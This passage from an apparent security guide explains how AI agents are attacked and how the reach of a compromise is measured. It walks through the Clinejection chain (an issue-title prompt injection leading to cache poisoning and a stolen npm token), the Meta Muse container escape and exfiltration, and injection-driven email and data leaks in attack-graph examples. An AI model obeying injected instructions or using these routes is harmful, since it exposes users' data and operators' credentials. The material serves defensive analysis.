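A chain of such steps probably led to a break-in at the Cline project in February 2026. The target was the project's release system, not the Cline agent on users' computers. The main source is *Clinejection* by the security researcher Adnan Khan, which reprints the emails he received from Cline.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an agent to sort new issues on GitHub. It used Claude Opus 4.5 and ran as an automated job on GitHub's servers. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The job's configuration inserted the issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, so a stranger's text became part of the operator's instructions.

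Khan found that a title could cause the agent to install an attacker's software package. Packages can include a script that runs during installation, before the model can inspect it. The attacker's code would then run in the sorting job. As Willison (2026) points out, this job had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published a test version every night.

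The attacker's code couldn't overwrite cached files, but GitHub deletes the least recently used ones when a project's cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. The code could fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to delete the genuine files, and save malicious ones under the same names. The nightly job would load them at about 2 a.m. and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials. Those credentials also worked for normal releases, because Cline published test and normal versions under the same identities.

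| Step | What the attacker gains | Why the far side accepts it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The title enters the prompt | Text in the operator's instructions | The job accepts issues from anyone | Job configuration |
| 2. The agent installs a package | Code running in the sorting job | The shell trusts the agent | Reproduced in a copy of the project |
| 3. The code replaces cached files | Influence over the nightly job | The cache accepts files from either job | Suspicious failures in the job logs |
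| 4. The nightly job loads the files | Publishing credentials | The job trusts the cache | Cline confirmed an exposed credential, but not this route |
| 5. The attacker publishes a version | Code on users' computers | The npm registry accepts a valid credential | Confirmed by Cline |

The only check the attacker defeats is the model's training against injections. Steps 2 to 4 are escalation actions, and removing either the agent's shell access or the shared cache would have broken this path.

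Khan tested only the first two steps, in a copy of the project. Claude ran the planted command in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. The same model's 0.5% rate in the prompt injection competition would have been a poor predictor of this result, partly because participants could plant text only in content the agent read during its task.

Khan reported the problem on 1 January and wrote to Cline several more times without a substantive answer. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly jobs failed in a way that suggested someone had tampered with the cache, possibly using a tool Khan had published. He made the problem public on 9 February, and Cline removed the sorting job the same day. Cline also tried to replace its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

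On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) confirms that this version contained an added script that installed OpenClaw on users' computers. Cline withdrew the version after about eight hours. Closing the entry point had not stopped the attacker, because the token still worked more than a week later.

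How the attacker got the token is less certain. The investigation *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test and used the injection against the sorting agent before Khan disclosed it. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed the method, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the word "reportedly". Khan calls the sorting job the most obvious route but says it is unclear whether the attacker started there. The record should therefore mark the injection as demonstrated in a copy, the unauthorised release as confirmed, and the connection between them as probable.

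## Blast radius: how far the harm can reach

As far as anyone knows, the attacker with Cline's stolen publishing token released only one malicious version. The attacker could have used the same token to do much more harm, for instance by releasing a version with a script that stole users' passwords.

An access token's blast radius is everything an attacker could read, change or stop with it, including access that is never used in normal operation. Models, tools, accounts and data stores each have a blast radius too. To find it, the analyst assumes that the attacker already controls the component and works out what could follow. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* recommends containing the consequences with controls outside the model, such as isolated credentials and filters on outgoing traffic.

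Blast radius is easy to confuse with severity, realised damage and likelihood. Severity describes how bad one flaw is. An official severity score for EchoLeak is the same for every customer, but the attack could expose more at a company where employees could open every internal website than at one with strict permissions. Realised damage is the harm that actually happened, and nobody has reported any from EchoLeak. Likelihood is the chance that an attacker takes over the component. Analysts need to estimate likelihood to decide what to fix first, but they should keep that estimate separate from blast radius, because otherwise a low estimate can hide a very large reach.

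### The dimensions of reach

A single number rarely describes a blast radius well. The analyst can instead go through six dimensions:

- data: what the attacker could read or copy;
- actions: what they could change, delete, send or buy;
- users: whose data and accounts these are;
- connected systems: which other services accept the component's credentials or requests;
- duration: how long the attacker's influence lasts;
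- reversibility: what the victim can restore afterwards.

How long the harm lasts depends heavily on the agent's memory. An injection that affects one conversation can usually expose only what the agent can reach during that conversation. If the agent saves the attacker's instruction and loads it into every later conversation, the blast radius also includes data that don't exist yet. Embrace The Red's *DEF CON Copirate 365 talk* describes such an attack on Microsoft Copilot, in which one compromise let the attacker take emails, passwords and other data from any future conversation. Microsoft fixed the flaws in early 2026. To estimate the reach of such an attack, an analyst must assume how long it would go unnoticed. If a user discusses five confidential documents a day with the assistant and finds the planted memory after 30 days, the attack has exposed 150 documents in addition to anything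 the assistant could already reach.

A shared store lets harm reach other users. Suppose an intern's agent can read only one harmless folder but can also write to the team's shared notes. The finance director's agent reads those notes and has access to the payroll. If the director's agent follows an instruction planted in the notes, it acts with the director's permissions, so the blast radius of the intern's agent includes the payroll. Analysts reviewing a shared store should therefore check who reads it as well as what it contains.

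Even within one incident, some harms are easier to reverse than others. The victim can replace a stolen password and delete a false calendar entry, but can't take back a copied medical record.

### A calculation on a permission graph

A permission graph shows which components can use or control which others. In this invented example, a company has a support agent that answers customers' questions:

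```
support agent ── reads ─────► customer records
support agent ── reads ─────► settings folder
support agent ── asks ──────► billing agent
settings folder ── holds a login token for ──► mail account
billing agent ── issues refunds from ────────► payment account
```

To find the blast radius of the support agent, the analyst starts with that agent and adds whatever the arrows lead to, one round at a time:

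```
Reach(0)   = {support agent}
Reach(k+1) = Reach(k) ∪ {nodes with an arrow from a node in Reach(k)}
Stop when a round adds nothing new.
```

| Round | What it adds | How the attacker gets there | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer records | The agent's own permission | Nothing further |
| 1 | Settings folder | The agent's own permission | Nothing further |
| 1 | Billing agent | The agent may send it requests | The billing agent follows the attacker's request |
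| 2 | Mail account | The login token in the folder | The token is valid and the mail service accepts it |
| 2 | Payment account | The billing agent's right to issue refunds | The billing agent has followed the request |

A third round adds nothing. The support agent has no listed permissions for mail or money, but an attacker who controls it may be able to reach both. The mail account would also give the attacker a way to send out the customer records.

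The arrows represent different abilities. The support agent can read the customer records but can't change them, so an attacker could leak the records but not falsify them through this route. The arrow to the billing agent means only that the support agent may send it requests. The analyst should therefore report two results. With rights and credentials alone, the attacker reaches the records, the folder and the mail account. If the billing agent carries out the support agent's requests, the attacker also reaches the payment account.

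Limits on single actions can also make the possible harm look smaller than it is. If the billing agent can refund up to €500 at a time, 100 refunds can cost €50,000 unless the company has set a daily limit.

Dunagan and colleagues ran the same calculation on login rights in company networks, and it depends on a complete map in both cases. The example stops at the mail account only because the graph ends there. If other services send password-reset links to that account, a third round would add all of those services.

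### The formula in "Bounded Agents"

A company can also build its system so that the reach shrinks whenever one agent passes work to another. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a design in which a program outside the model checks every tool call, and proves a limit on the blast radius of each agent in a chain of delegation. The chain starts with a person, who gives a task to an orchestrator, which can pass parts of it to sub-agents. The formula for the maximal blast radius is:

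```
BRmax(p_i) = R(S(p_i)) ∩ { r : blast(r) ≤ βmax(p_i) − βconsumed(p_i) }
```

The symbols have these meanings:

- `p_i` is the member of the chain at position i, and `p_0` is the person;
- `S(p_i)` is that member's scope, which lists its permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, and the combinations of actions it may not carry out;
- `R(S(p_i))` is the set of resources in that scope;
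- `r` is a single resource, and `blast(r)` is its score between 0 and 1;
- `βmax(p_i)` is the ceiling on the total score the member may use up;
- `βconsumed(p_i)` is the score already used up, including what earlier members of the chain used;
- `∩` means that a resource has to belong to both sets.

A resource is therefore within an agent's maximal blast radius if the agent may use it and its score fits into the remaining budget.

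#### Why it cannot grow

The proof compares an agent with the one that delegated to it, its parent.

1. The agent's scope is the overlap between its parent's scope and the scope of its own role. An overlap can't contain a resource that the parent lacks.
2. The agent's ceiling is no higher than its parent's, and it inherits at least its parent's consumption. Its remaining budget is therefore no larger.
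3. Any resource that passes both tests for the agent also passes them for the parent, so `BRmax(p_i) ⊆ BRmax(p_(i−1))`.

The same argument applies to every later delegation, so the maximal blast radius can't grow anywhere along the chain.

#### A numerical example

Muruaga calculates a resource's score from how many people and systems it affects, how irreversible the harm is, and how sensitive the data are. With the default weights, the formula is:

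```
blast(r) = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity
```

The paper gives illustrative values for five resources:

| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Customer's personal record | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Email to an outsider | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
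| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

Suppose the session starts with a ceiling of 2.0, and each delegation multiplies it by 0.7, Muruaga's default. The orchestrator opens the team document, which uses 0.40, and then delegates to a sub-agent.

| | Orchestrator | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted resources | Calendar, document, customer record, email | Document, customer record, email |
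| Ceiling | 1.40 | 0.98 |
| Already consumed | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Remaining budget | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Maximal blast radius | All four | Document only |

The narrower scope removes the calendar, and the smaller budget removes the customer record and email.

The result depends heavily on the ceiling. With a session ceiling of 1.0, the orchestrator would start with 0.70 and couldn't email outsiders. If the ceiling stayed at 1.40 after the delegation, the sub-agent could still use the customer record and email. The theorem would still hold, because it only rules out growth in reach.

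The set also lists resources that fit the budget individually, even if they exceed it together. The orchestrator has 1.00 left, so it can open the customer record or send an email, but not both, because their scores total 1.50. Each resource has one score, whatever the action, so reading the production database uses as much of the budget as wiping it. Muruaga's design has a separate approval check that scores the action itself.

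The theorem follows almost directly from how the system computes scopes and budgets, so it is reliable for systems built this way. It has little bearing on the many agents whose tools run with all of the user's rights. Muruaga's software gave the expected result in all 99 test scenarios, which had chains of two to eight delegations. These tests show that the program matches the model, but the paper reports no data from systems in real use.

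### What the proof leaves out

According to the paper, if an attacker compromises a sub-agent, the scope and budget at that position limit the damage. This holds for the sub-agent's own actions, but a sub-agent normally reports to its orchestrator. In the example, the sub-agent can't send email, but it could return a summary saying that the customer has asked for a copy of his record to be sent to a certain address. The orchestrator may open the record. A tighter budget wouldn't necessarily prevent the theft, because the summary could instead include details from the confidential team document and ask the orchestrator to email only those.

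The orchestrator must still stay within its own limits, because the checking program treats messages from sub-agents as data, not permission. The system may also forbid the orchestrator from combining reading confidential documents with sending outside mail. An analyst should therefore use the maximal blast radius of the highest agent that reads the sub-agent's output, unless a rule blocks the particular action. Such rules have to be complete. On InjecAgent, a public set of 1,054 test attacks, Muruaga's full list of forbidden combinations stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. When one pair was missing from the list, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded.

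Another gap is that the program keeps its record of earlier actions for only one session. When Muruaga tested an attack that read data in one session and sent it out in another, the program did not block it, which the paper lists as a known limitation. An attacker who can plant an instruction in an agent's memory could split an attack across sessions like this.

The theorem also covers only a single chain. If the orchestrator starts two sub-agents in parallel, each may inherit the remaining budget of 0.58, and each could then open a document that uses 0.40. Neither exceeds its own limit, but together they use 0.80, more than the 0.58 that remained. To prevent this, the infrastructure would have to count their consumption jointly, which the proof does not cover.

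Restrictions still leave an attacker able to cause any harm inside the blast radius. With the full set of restrictions in place, attacks succeeded in 60.4% of the 510 InjecAgent cases that aim at direct harm, because these attacks needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take.

### Reach as one part of risk

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, use "blast radius" more narrowly. They rate the risk of a proposed action by its worst aspect:

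```
risk = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)
```

The proposed system uses scope to measure blast radius. Scope is low for an action confined to one user's session and high for one that can affect global settings, critical infrastructure or a system shared by many customers. The risk score excludes likelihood by design. The system compares this score with its level of trust in the agent's current information and plan, and blocks the action if trust is too low.

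Muruaga takes a weighted average where Shi and colleagues take the maximum, and this can change how resources rank. By Muruaga's scores, the production database is the most dangerous of the five resources. Taking the maximum of the same values gives the database 0.9, below the customer record and the email, which both get 1.0. The two formulas can also give very different scores for the same resource. A resource with a sensitivity of 1.0 and values of 0.1 for scope and irreversibility would get 0.28 from the weighted average and 1.0 from the maximum.

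The maximum seems safer for deciding whether to allow a single action, since averaging can mask a severe harm. But it gives a secret that affects one person the same score as a secret that affects a million. The analyst still needs a list of what the attacker can reach. Shi and colleagues mention methods that produce such a list from a permission graph, but their formula doesn't specify how to turn the list into a number.

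One of their cases also shows harm that a permission graph would miss. In December 2025, the Doubao AI phone reportedly caused services such as WeChat and Alipay to freeze many users' accounts. Its agent had tapped the screen much faster than a person could to get tickets or flash-sale goods for the user, and the services treated it as a bot. There was no attacker, and the agent had permission to tap. But an attacker who could make an agent behave like this could lock users out of their accounts, so the analyst should consider how outside services react to an agent's actions as well as which services it can use.

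### Salesloft Drift: one supplier, many customers

Drift is a chat assistant, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that companies put on their websites. Many customers connected it to their Salesforce databases so that it could pass on what visitors wrote. These connections use OAuth tokens, credentials that let one service act in another without the user's password, and Drift stored the tokens for its customers.

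According to Salesloft's account of the investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response company, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens. Google's threat intelligence researchers reported that the attacker used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce databases. The attacker searched the data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

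On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens for that connection. Later that month, Google found that the attacker had also read email in a few Google Workspace accounts linked to Drift. It then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

The attacker didn't have to mislead the chat assistant's model. A customer reviewing its own connection would have seen one application with access to one database, which may have looked acceptable. But the blast radius of Drift's token store covered all the access that all the customers had granted. Like the token in the support agent's settings folder, the passwords and keys inside the stolen data could then extend it to further systems.

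### Meta Muse: one user's machine

Muse is a personal agent that Meta launched in the United States on 8 September 2026. It works through the accounts a user connects to it and can make purchases. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse runs in Meta's cloud on a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. Gear Live (2026) quotes Meta's claim that each machine is "contained so no one else's agent can reach it". Sentinel, a second program on the same machine, is supposed to approve everything Muse sends to the internet.

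The security company NebuSec published an attack on this design on 20 November. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* describes the steps:

1. The researchers had Muse export a malicious web page as a document. Muse uses the Chromium browser for this, and the page ran their code inside the agent's container, an isolated part of the virtual machine.
2. They used a weakness in how Sentinel handles outgoing requests to send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server. They could also change both.
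3. They used flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to break out of the container and take full control of the virtual machine. This gave them the credentials that Muse itself isn't supposed to see, and a way around Sentinel's restrictions.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the theft of conversations and memories triggered no approval prompt. The researchers worked in a laboratory, and NebuSec says the Muse team has fixed all the flaws.

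| | Salesloft Drift | Muse chain |
|---|---|---|
| Component taken over | A store of many customers' tokens | One user's virtual machine |
| Data | Salesforce records and some email | Conversations, memories and credentials |
| Actions | What each token allowed | Changing memories, and using the credentials in the user's accounts |
| Users | Over 700 organisations potentially affected | One user |
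| Connected systems | Salesforce, Google Workspace and other linked services | The accounts the user has connected |
| Duration | At least ten days of data theft | Until the fix, or longer for changed memories and stolen credentials |
| Reversibility | Tokens are replaceable, copied data are not | Credentials are replaceable, copied conversations are not |
| Known damage | Theft from real customers | None |

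The Muse attack reached almost everything that one person had entrusted to the agent, but the researchers did not show a way to reach other users. TechRadar writes that they did not demonstrate such a step, while Sada El-Balad's *ثغرة خطيرة في مساعد ميتا ميوز* writes that they were unable to take it. The difference matters because the result is some evidence of a strong boundary between users only if the researchers made a serious attempt and failed.

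UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch* relays a 404 Media report that Meta's engineers found several ways out of Muse's virtual machine a few weeks before the launch. At least one could have given an ordinary Muse user access to confidential internal databases, and an escape of this kind can also lead to other users' machines. Meta fixed these flaws before the launch, so the analyst should record a route from one Muse user to another as theoretical. The route still deserves attention because a single further step could multiply the number of victims. The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* cites an estimate of 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks.

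Separate machines also don't protect data that leave them by design. Users could share a Muse conversation through a link, and the link's address contained the conversation's title. Engadget's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* reports that researchers found 6,800 of these links in public records of internet addresses. Nobody had to break into a virtual machine to read the conversations, which included a loan application and internal company documents.

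An earlier flaw in Muse shows the difference between severity and reach. In September, an outside researcher reported a way into a user's virtual machine, including the emails and files on it. Meta first rated the flaw SEV-2 on its internal scale and then lowered the rating to SEV-3, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. The attack worked only if the user asked Muse to process a malicious link and then clicked "allow" on a warning. The lower rating may reflect these conditions, although Meta said only that it had miscategorised the flaw. The change didn't reduce what an attacker could read after getting in.

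### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Calculating a blast radius takes time, but two quick tests can show which agents need the calculation most urgently. Willison proposed the first in June 2025 and called it the lethal trifecta. An agent has the trifecta if it can access private data, reads content an attacker may have written, and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker may then be able to make the agent send out the private data. Removing any one of the three properties prevents this kind of theft.

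The test is useful because people without security training can apply it, but they have to interpret "communicate" broadly. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot couldn't send email by itself, but the data left through an image that the browser loaded.

The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it misses harm that doesn't require sending data out. In the smart home that Ji and colleagues tested, a guest left a message that made the agent open the front door. The guest didn't need private data or an outside connection.

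Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, covers more of these cases. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person should supervise it, or the developer should add another reliable check. The smart home agent breaks this rule if the developer counts the door lock as a sensitive system.

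Willison welcomed the rule but objected that an agent with untrustworthy input and the ability to change things can do harm without access to private data. The break-in at Cline probably followed such a path. The issue-sorting job had no access to the publishing credentials, so a developer could reasonably have concluded that its agent had only two of the three properties. The danger came from the shared cache, and neither test covers shared stores.

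Both tests also cover only what an agent itself reads and does. They would not have flagged the theft from Drift's customers, because the attacker took the tokens from the supplier's cloud environment and used them without the agent.

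## Finding paths with attack graphs

The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two are not enough to find a path that runs through several components. An analyst can trace such a path by hand in a small system, and a program can search for one in a larger system if someone describes that system in a form the program can use.

### Facts, rules and derivation

The description consists of facts and rules. A fact records a component, a connection, a permission or a known weakness. A rule specifies what the attacker gains if certain facts hold. Like the blast radius calculation, the program works in rounds, adding each gain to the list of facts until nothing new follows. However, a rule can require several facts at once, whereas each arrow in a permission graph has a single starting point.

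Suppose a company's AI assistant reads incoming email and entries from a contact form on its website. The assistant can open the company's contracts and send email, and its answers appear on a chat page that loads images from external URLs.

```
F1  writes(stranger, mail)         F5  opens(assistant, contracts)
F2  writes(stranger, form)         F6  exit(assistant, email)
F3  reads(assistant, mail)         F7  exit(assistant, image)
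F4  reads(assistant, form)

Rule 1   steers(X, A)      if  writes(X, C)   and  reads(A, C)
Rule 2   loads(X, A, D)    if  steers(X, A)   and  opens(A, D)
Rule 3   gets(X, D)        if  loads(X, A, D) and  exit(A, E)
```

The capital letters are placeholders. Under Rule 1, X can steer agent A if X can write to a channel C that A reads. This rule rests on Dehghantanha's pessimistic assumption that the model may follow any instruction that reaches it. Under Rule 2, X can then make A load the data D into its context window, and under Rule 3, X gets the data through an exit channel E.

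| Round | Rule | Facts it uses | New fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 1 | F1 and F3 | steers(stranger, assistant) |
| 2 | Rule 2 | F5 and the result of round 1 | loads(stranger, assistant, contracts) |
| 3 | Rule 3 | F6 and the result of round 2 | gets(stranger, contracts) |

A fourth round adds nothing. The table, read from top to bottom, gives an attack path in which a stranger emails an instruction and the assistant opens the contracts and mails them to the stranger. The program also finds that the stranger could steer the assistant through the form (F2 and F4) and get the contracts out through an image address (F7). There are four paths in total, because either way in can be combined with either way out. A fuller model would also treat the mail as something to steal.

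The attack graph is the program's record of every use of a rule. It has the same AND and OR structure as an attack tree, because all the conditions of a rule must hold, but one rule is enough to produce a fact.

### Cut sets

A cut set is a set of steps whose removal breaks every modelled path to a given outcome. The example has five steps:

- A: the stranger steers the assistant by mail;
- B: the stranger steers it through the form;
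- C: the assistant opens the contracts;
- D: the contracts leave by email;
- E: the contracts leave through an image address.

| Cut set | What the company could do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| C | Take away the assistant's access to contracts | Answers about contracts |
| A and B | Keep outsiders' text away from the assistant | Help with mail and form entries |
| D and E | Stop the assistant from sending mail, and block outside images | Sending mail, and some images |

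Removing A and D would not be enough, because the stranger could still use the form and an image address. To check a proposed cut set, the analyst deletes the facts behind its steps and reruns the derivation. Without F6 and F7, for instance, Rule 3 cannot apply.

The guarantee covers only the paths in the model. If the company's chat page could reach a forwarding service like the one in EchoLeak, D and E would no longer be a cut set.

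A program can look for cut sets by trying single steps first, then pairs, and so on. A graph with 40 steps has 780 pairs and over a trillion combinations in total, so searching for small cut sets is practical, but listing every cut set is much harder.

### MulVAL

Much of this work builds on MulVAL, a tool that Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) designed for company networks. A scanner on each machine reports that machine's vulnerabilities and settings as facts. MulVAL's rules describe general attack methods, such as taking over a server program that has a remotely exploitable flaw. When researchers discover a new flaw of a familiar kind, the analyst adds a fact without changing the rules.

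Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL on part of a real network with about 700 users. The scanner found four vulnerabilities on the workstations, but only one, in an image-reading library, gave an outside attacker a path to users' files. Exploiting any of the other three required access to the workstation, which only trusted users had. The administrators patched the image library and left the other three flaws unpatched, so they didn't have to restart machines that had been running for months.

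In a simulated attack on the same network, MulVAL derived a longer path from a web server through a file server to the workstations. The researchers moved the web pages off the file server and blocked incoming connections to the internal network. They then reran the analysis and found no remaining violations of the security policy.

### ATAG: an attack graph for agents

Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *ATAG*, extended MulVAL to applications made up of several agents. The paper appeared in June 2025. An analyst first describes the application with these facts:

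| Fact | What it records |
|---|---|
| `inputAgent` | An agent that receives the user's input |
| `outputAgent` | An agent that produces the final text or action |
| `execCode` | A tool that an agent can use |
| `hacl` | A direct channel between two agents |
| `dataFlow` | An indirect exchange, for example through shared storage |
| `externalInteraction` | Contact with a website, database or mail server |
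| `llmEngine` | The model behind an agent |
| `vulExists` | An attack known to work on a model |
| `missingGuardrail` | A missing protection, such as a filter on incoming text |

For channels between agents, the analyst also records whether messages pass through temporary memory, through memory that persists between runs, or directly from one agent's output to the other's input. Some names have changed meaning since MulVAL, where `hacl` stood for a permitted network connection and `execCode` meant that the attacker could run code.

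#### The vulnerability database

MulVAL could use public registers of software flaws, but Gandhi and colleagues found no equivalent for language models, so they started one. Their LLM vulnerability database has 44 records on 37 model versions, taken from three papers and their own tests. Each record describes an attack on a particular version and lists the technique, the tools the model had, the severity, and the success rate if the source reports one. In one record, planting a malicious file in a document collection succeeded 64% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Another record, for an attack that gets GPT-4o mini to reveal its operator's instructions, has no success rate.

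The database has 44 records for 37 versions, or little more than one attack per version. If it has no record of an attack on a model, the matching `vulExists` fact is missing and any rule that needs it can't apply. The graph will then make the model look immune, even if nobody has tested it.

#### The two test applications

The researchers built two applications to test ATAG, both running on GPT-4o mini.

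The first is a trip planner with three agents in a row. One extracts the city, dates and interests from the user's request, one researches the city online, and one writes the itinerary. In the attack, the request includes an instruction to prefer a certain travel blog. Hidden text on the blog praises a bar, and the itinerary sends the traveller to a location the attacker chose. ATAG's graph has three derived facts, one for each agent. The fact for the first agent is that it is open to prompt injection, because it takes the user's input, its model is vulnerable to malicious links, and it has no input filter.

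The second application answers email. An orchestrator directs four agents, which fetch messages, sort them into categories, rank them by urgency and write replies. The attacker sends test emails to learn which ones get an answer. In another email, the attacker threatens the categorising agent with termination and tells it to include its instructions in its output. The drafting agent then mails that output to the attacker. With this knowledge, the attacker writes a final email asking for recent messages with subjects such as "Confidential". The drafting agent searches the mailbox and replies with their subjects, senders and opening words. The graph for this application has six derived facts and ends in data leakage.

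Gandhi and colleagues conclude that ATAG captured all the attacks they demonstrated. Because they wrote the rules for these attacks, the tests show that ATAG can represent a known attack, but not that it can find an unknown one. They don't report how often the attacks worked or compare ATAG with a human analyst, and they leave larger applications to future work.

The entry points in both graphs also need explaining. In the trip planner, the malicious instruction is in the user's request, and the paper doesn't say how an attacker would get it there. An attacker who was also the user would only misdirect themselves. In the email application, the graph starts with a prompt injection in the orchestrator, because the rule covers agents that take the user's input. But the attacker in the scenario only sends email, which enters through the fetching agent.

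#### Building and scoring paths

ATAG then extracts paths from the graph:

1. It starts a path at each rule application that depends only on the original facts.
2. It looks for rules that use the path's latest result as a condition.
3. For each one, it copies the path and adds the new step.
4. It deletes the shorter version and repeats the process until no path can grow.

The published algorithm has no check for loops, so it would extend a circular path forever. The test applications don't cause this problem because their rules only lead in one direction.

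A more serious weakness is that each path is a single chain, while some rules require the results of several steps. For the email application, the algorithm would list four chains from the orchestrator to the data leakage. One chain links them directly, even though the data leakage rule also requires the categorising agent to have misfiled an email and the drafting agent to have leaked instructions. No chain contains every step the attack needs, so an analyst has to read all four together.

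A single agent's risk score is its number of connections multiplied by the success rate of known attacks on its model. The number of connections is a rough measure of impact. A payment agent that connects to only one other agent would score low, even though taking it over could be very costly.

To score a path, ATAG multiplies the scores of everything each rule depends on, then multiplies the result by the rule's weight. If several rules lead to the same result, it uses the highest score. In the email application, the orchestrator's score enters the final product four times, once for each chain. If that injection had a 50% chance of success, it alone would reduce the final score to about 6%. ATAG also doesn't specify which success rate to use when the database has none. The scores may help to sort paths roughly, but they are not probabilities of a successful attack.

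### AgentFlow: building the graph from code

ATAG needs someone to describe the application correctly. AgentFlow (Wang, Hou and colleagues, July 2026) extracts the description from the application's source code. In the paper's example, a research agent can search the web and hand its work to an operations agent, which can send email. A web page may therefore influence an email. The developer sets up the handover as an option when creating the research agent, so a conventional analysis program, which looks for functions that call each other, could miss this path.

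AgentFlow recognises 143 such constructs in five popular toolkits for building agents. Its graph has nodes for agents, prompts, models, tools, memories and control policies, such as a rule that a person must approve an action. The edges show which components belong together, where control can pass and where data can flow. AgentFlow reports a risk if three conditions hold:

- data from a prompt can reach an agent;
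- control can pass from that agent to a sensitive tool;
- the agent can supply the tool's input.

The analyst still has to find out whether an attacker can influence the prompt before treating such a report as an attack path. The published query also doesn't exclude tools that need a person's approval.

Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub and found risks in 238 of them (4.4%), with 4,357 separate findings. The sensitive tools could send data out in 129 projects, access files in 74, query databases in 42 and run commands or code in 41. Some projects belong to more than one group. The median analysis took 14 seconds.

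Two of the researchers checked 100 reports against the source code and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, data could reach the tool, but AgentFlow treated the tool as more dangerous than it was. Some of these tools could only read files, for example, and others were restricted calculators. A better list of dangerous tools would therefore remove many of these false alarms.

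The researchers also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow hadn't reported, and found nine missed risks. The paper doesn't give the total number of such agents in the projects, but if there are 5,000, a 9% rate would mean about 450 missed risks. Most of the agents AgentFlow missed had developers who wrote their own code for running commands or connecting tools. AgentFlow also doesn't cover finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw.

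On a sample of 60 projects, AgentFlow recovered a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges, while two older tools recovered at most 4 nodes and 2 edges. These figures measure how much each tool extracted, so they are weak evidence of accuracy. The audit of 200 cases is better evidence, although it relied on reading code and nobody tried to exploit the vulnerabilities.

### Toxic flow analysis

Many users assemble an agent by connecting ready-made tools, often through MCP servers, so there is no program for AgentFlow to read. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, introduced toxic flow analysis for such agents in July 2025. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* defines a toxic flow as a sequence of actions that leads from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to an exit channel. A toxic flow can occur even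 when every tool in it works as designed.

Invariant Labs' main example is an attack through GitHub's MCP server. A stranger posts an issue containing planted instructions, and an agent that reads it leaks sensitive data from a repository it can access. Invariant Labs points out that this works even if every tool is trustworthy, because untrusted people can post text on GitHub.

Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes a method that builds a graph of the possible sequences of tool calls. It labels each tool by how far the user can trust it, how sensitive its data are and whether it could send data out. It then finds and scores the sequences that would break security. It can also use records of what agents did in operation.

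Invariant Labs argues that the analyst has to consider every possible combination of tools, which means more than a million for an agent with 20 tools. The labels make most of this work unnecessary. If the agent can call its tools in any order, the analyst only needs to check whether the tools together provide all three parts of the lethal trifecta, though the graph also shows which tools are responsible. The graph can be more useful when the order is restricted, for example when a tool is available only after a login.

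Neither Invariant Labs nor Snyk Labs reports how many toxic flows the method finds or how many of its warnings are false. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) calls the method a primary technique for examining agents, but in April 2026 Thoughtworks still listed it under "Assess", its category for techniques worth exploring.

### Too many routes to list

An agent with five tools can make ten calls in almost 10 million sequences. If nothing limits the number of calls, there are infinitely many routes.

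Early attack graphs for networks had a similar problem because each node described the complete state of the network. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) tested one such graph generator on a network of ten machines with five vulnerabilities each. The generator took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges.

The usual remedy is to assume that an attacker never loses anything it has gained. In *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002) showed that this assumption makes the work grow polynomially instead of exponentially, so very large networks become manageable. The order of the steps no longer matters, so the graph needs a node for each fact but not for each combination of facts. Thirty true-or-false facts have over a billion combinations, but the program only has to derive the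 30 facts. Ou, Boyer and McQueen used this approach to generate graphs for 1,000 fully connected machines on an ordinary computer of the time.

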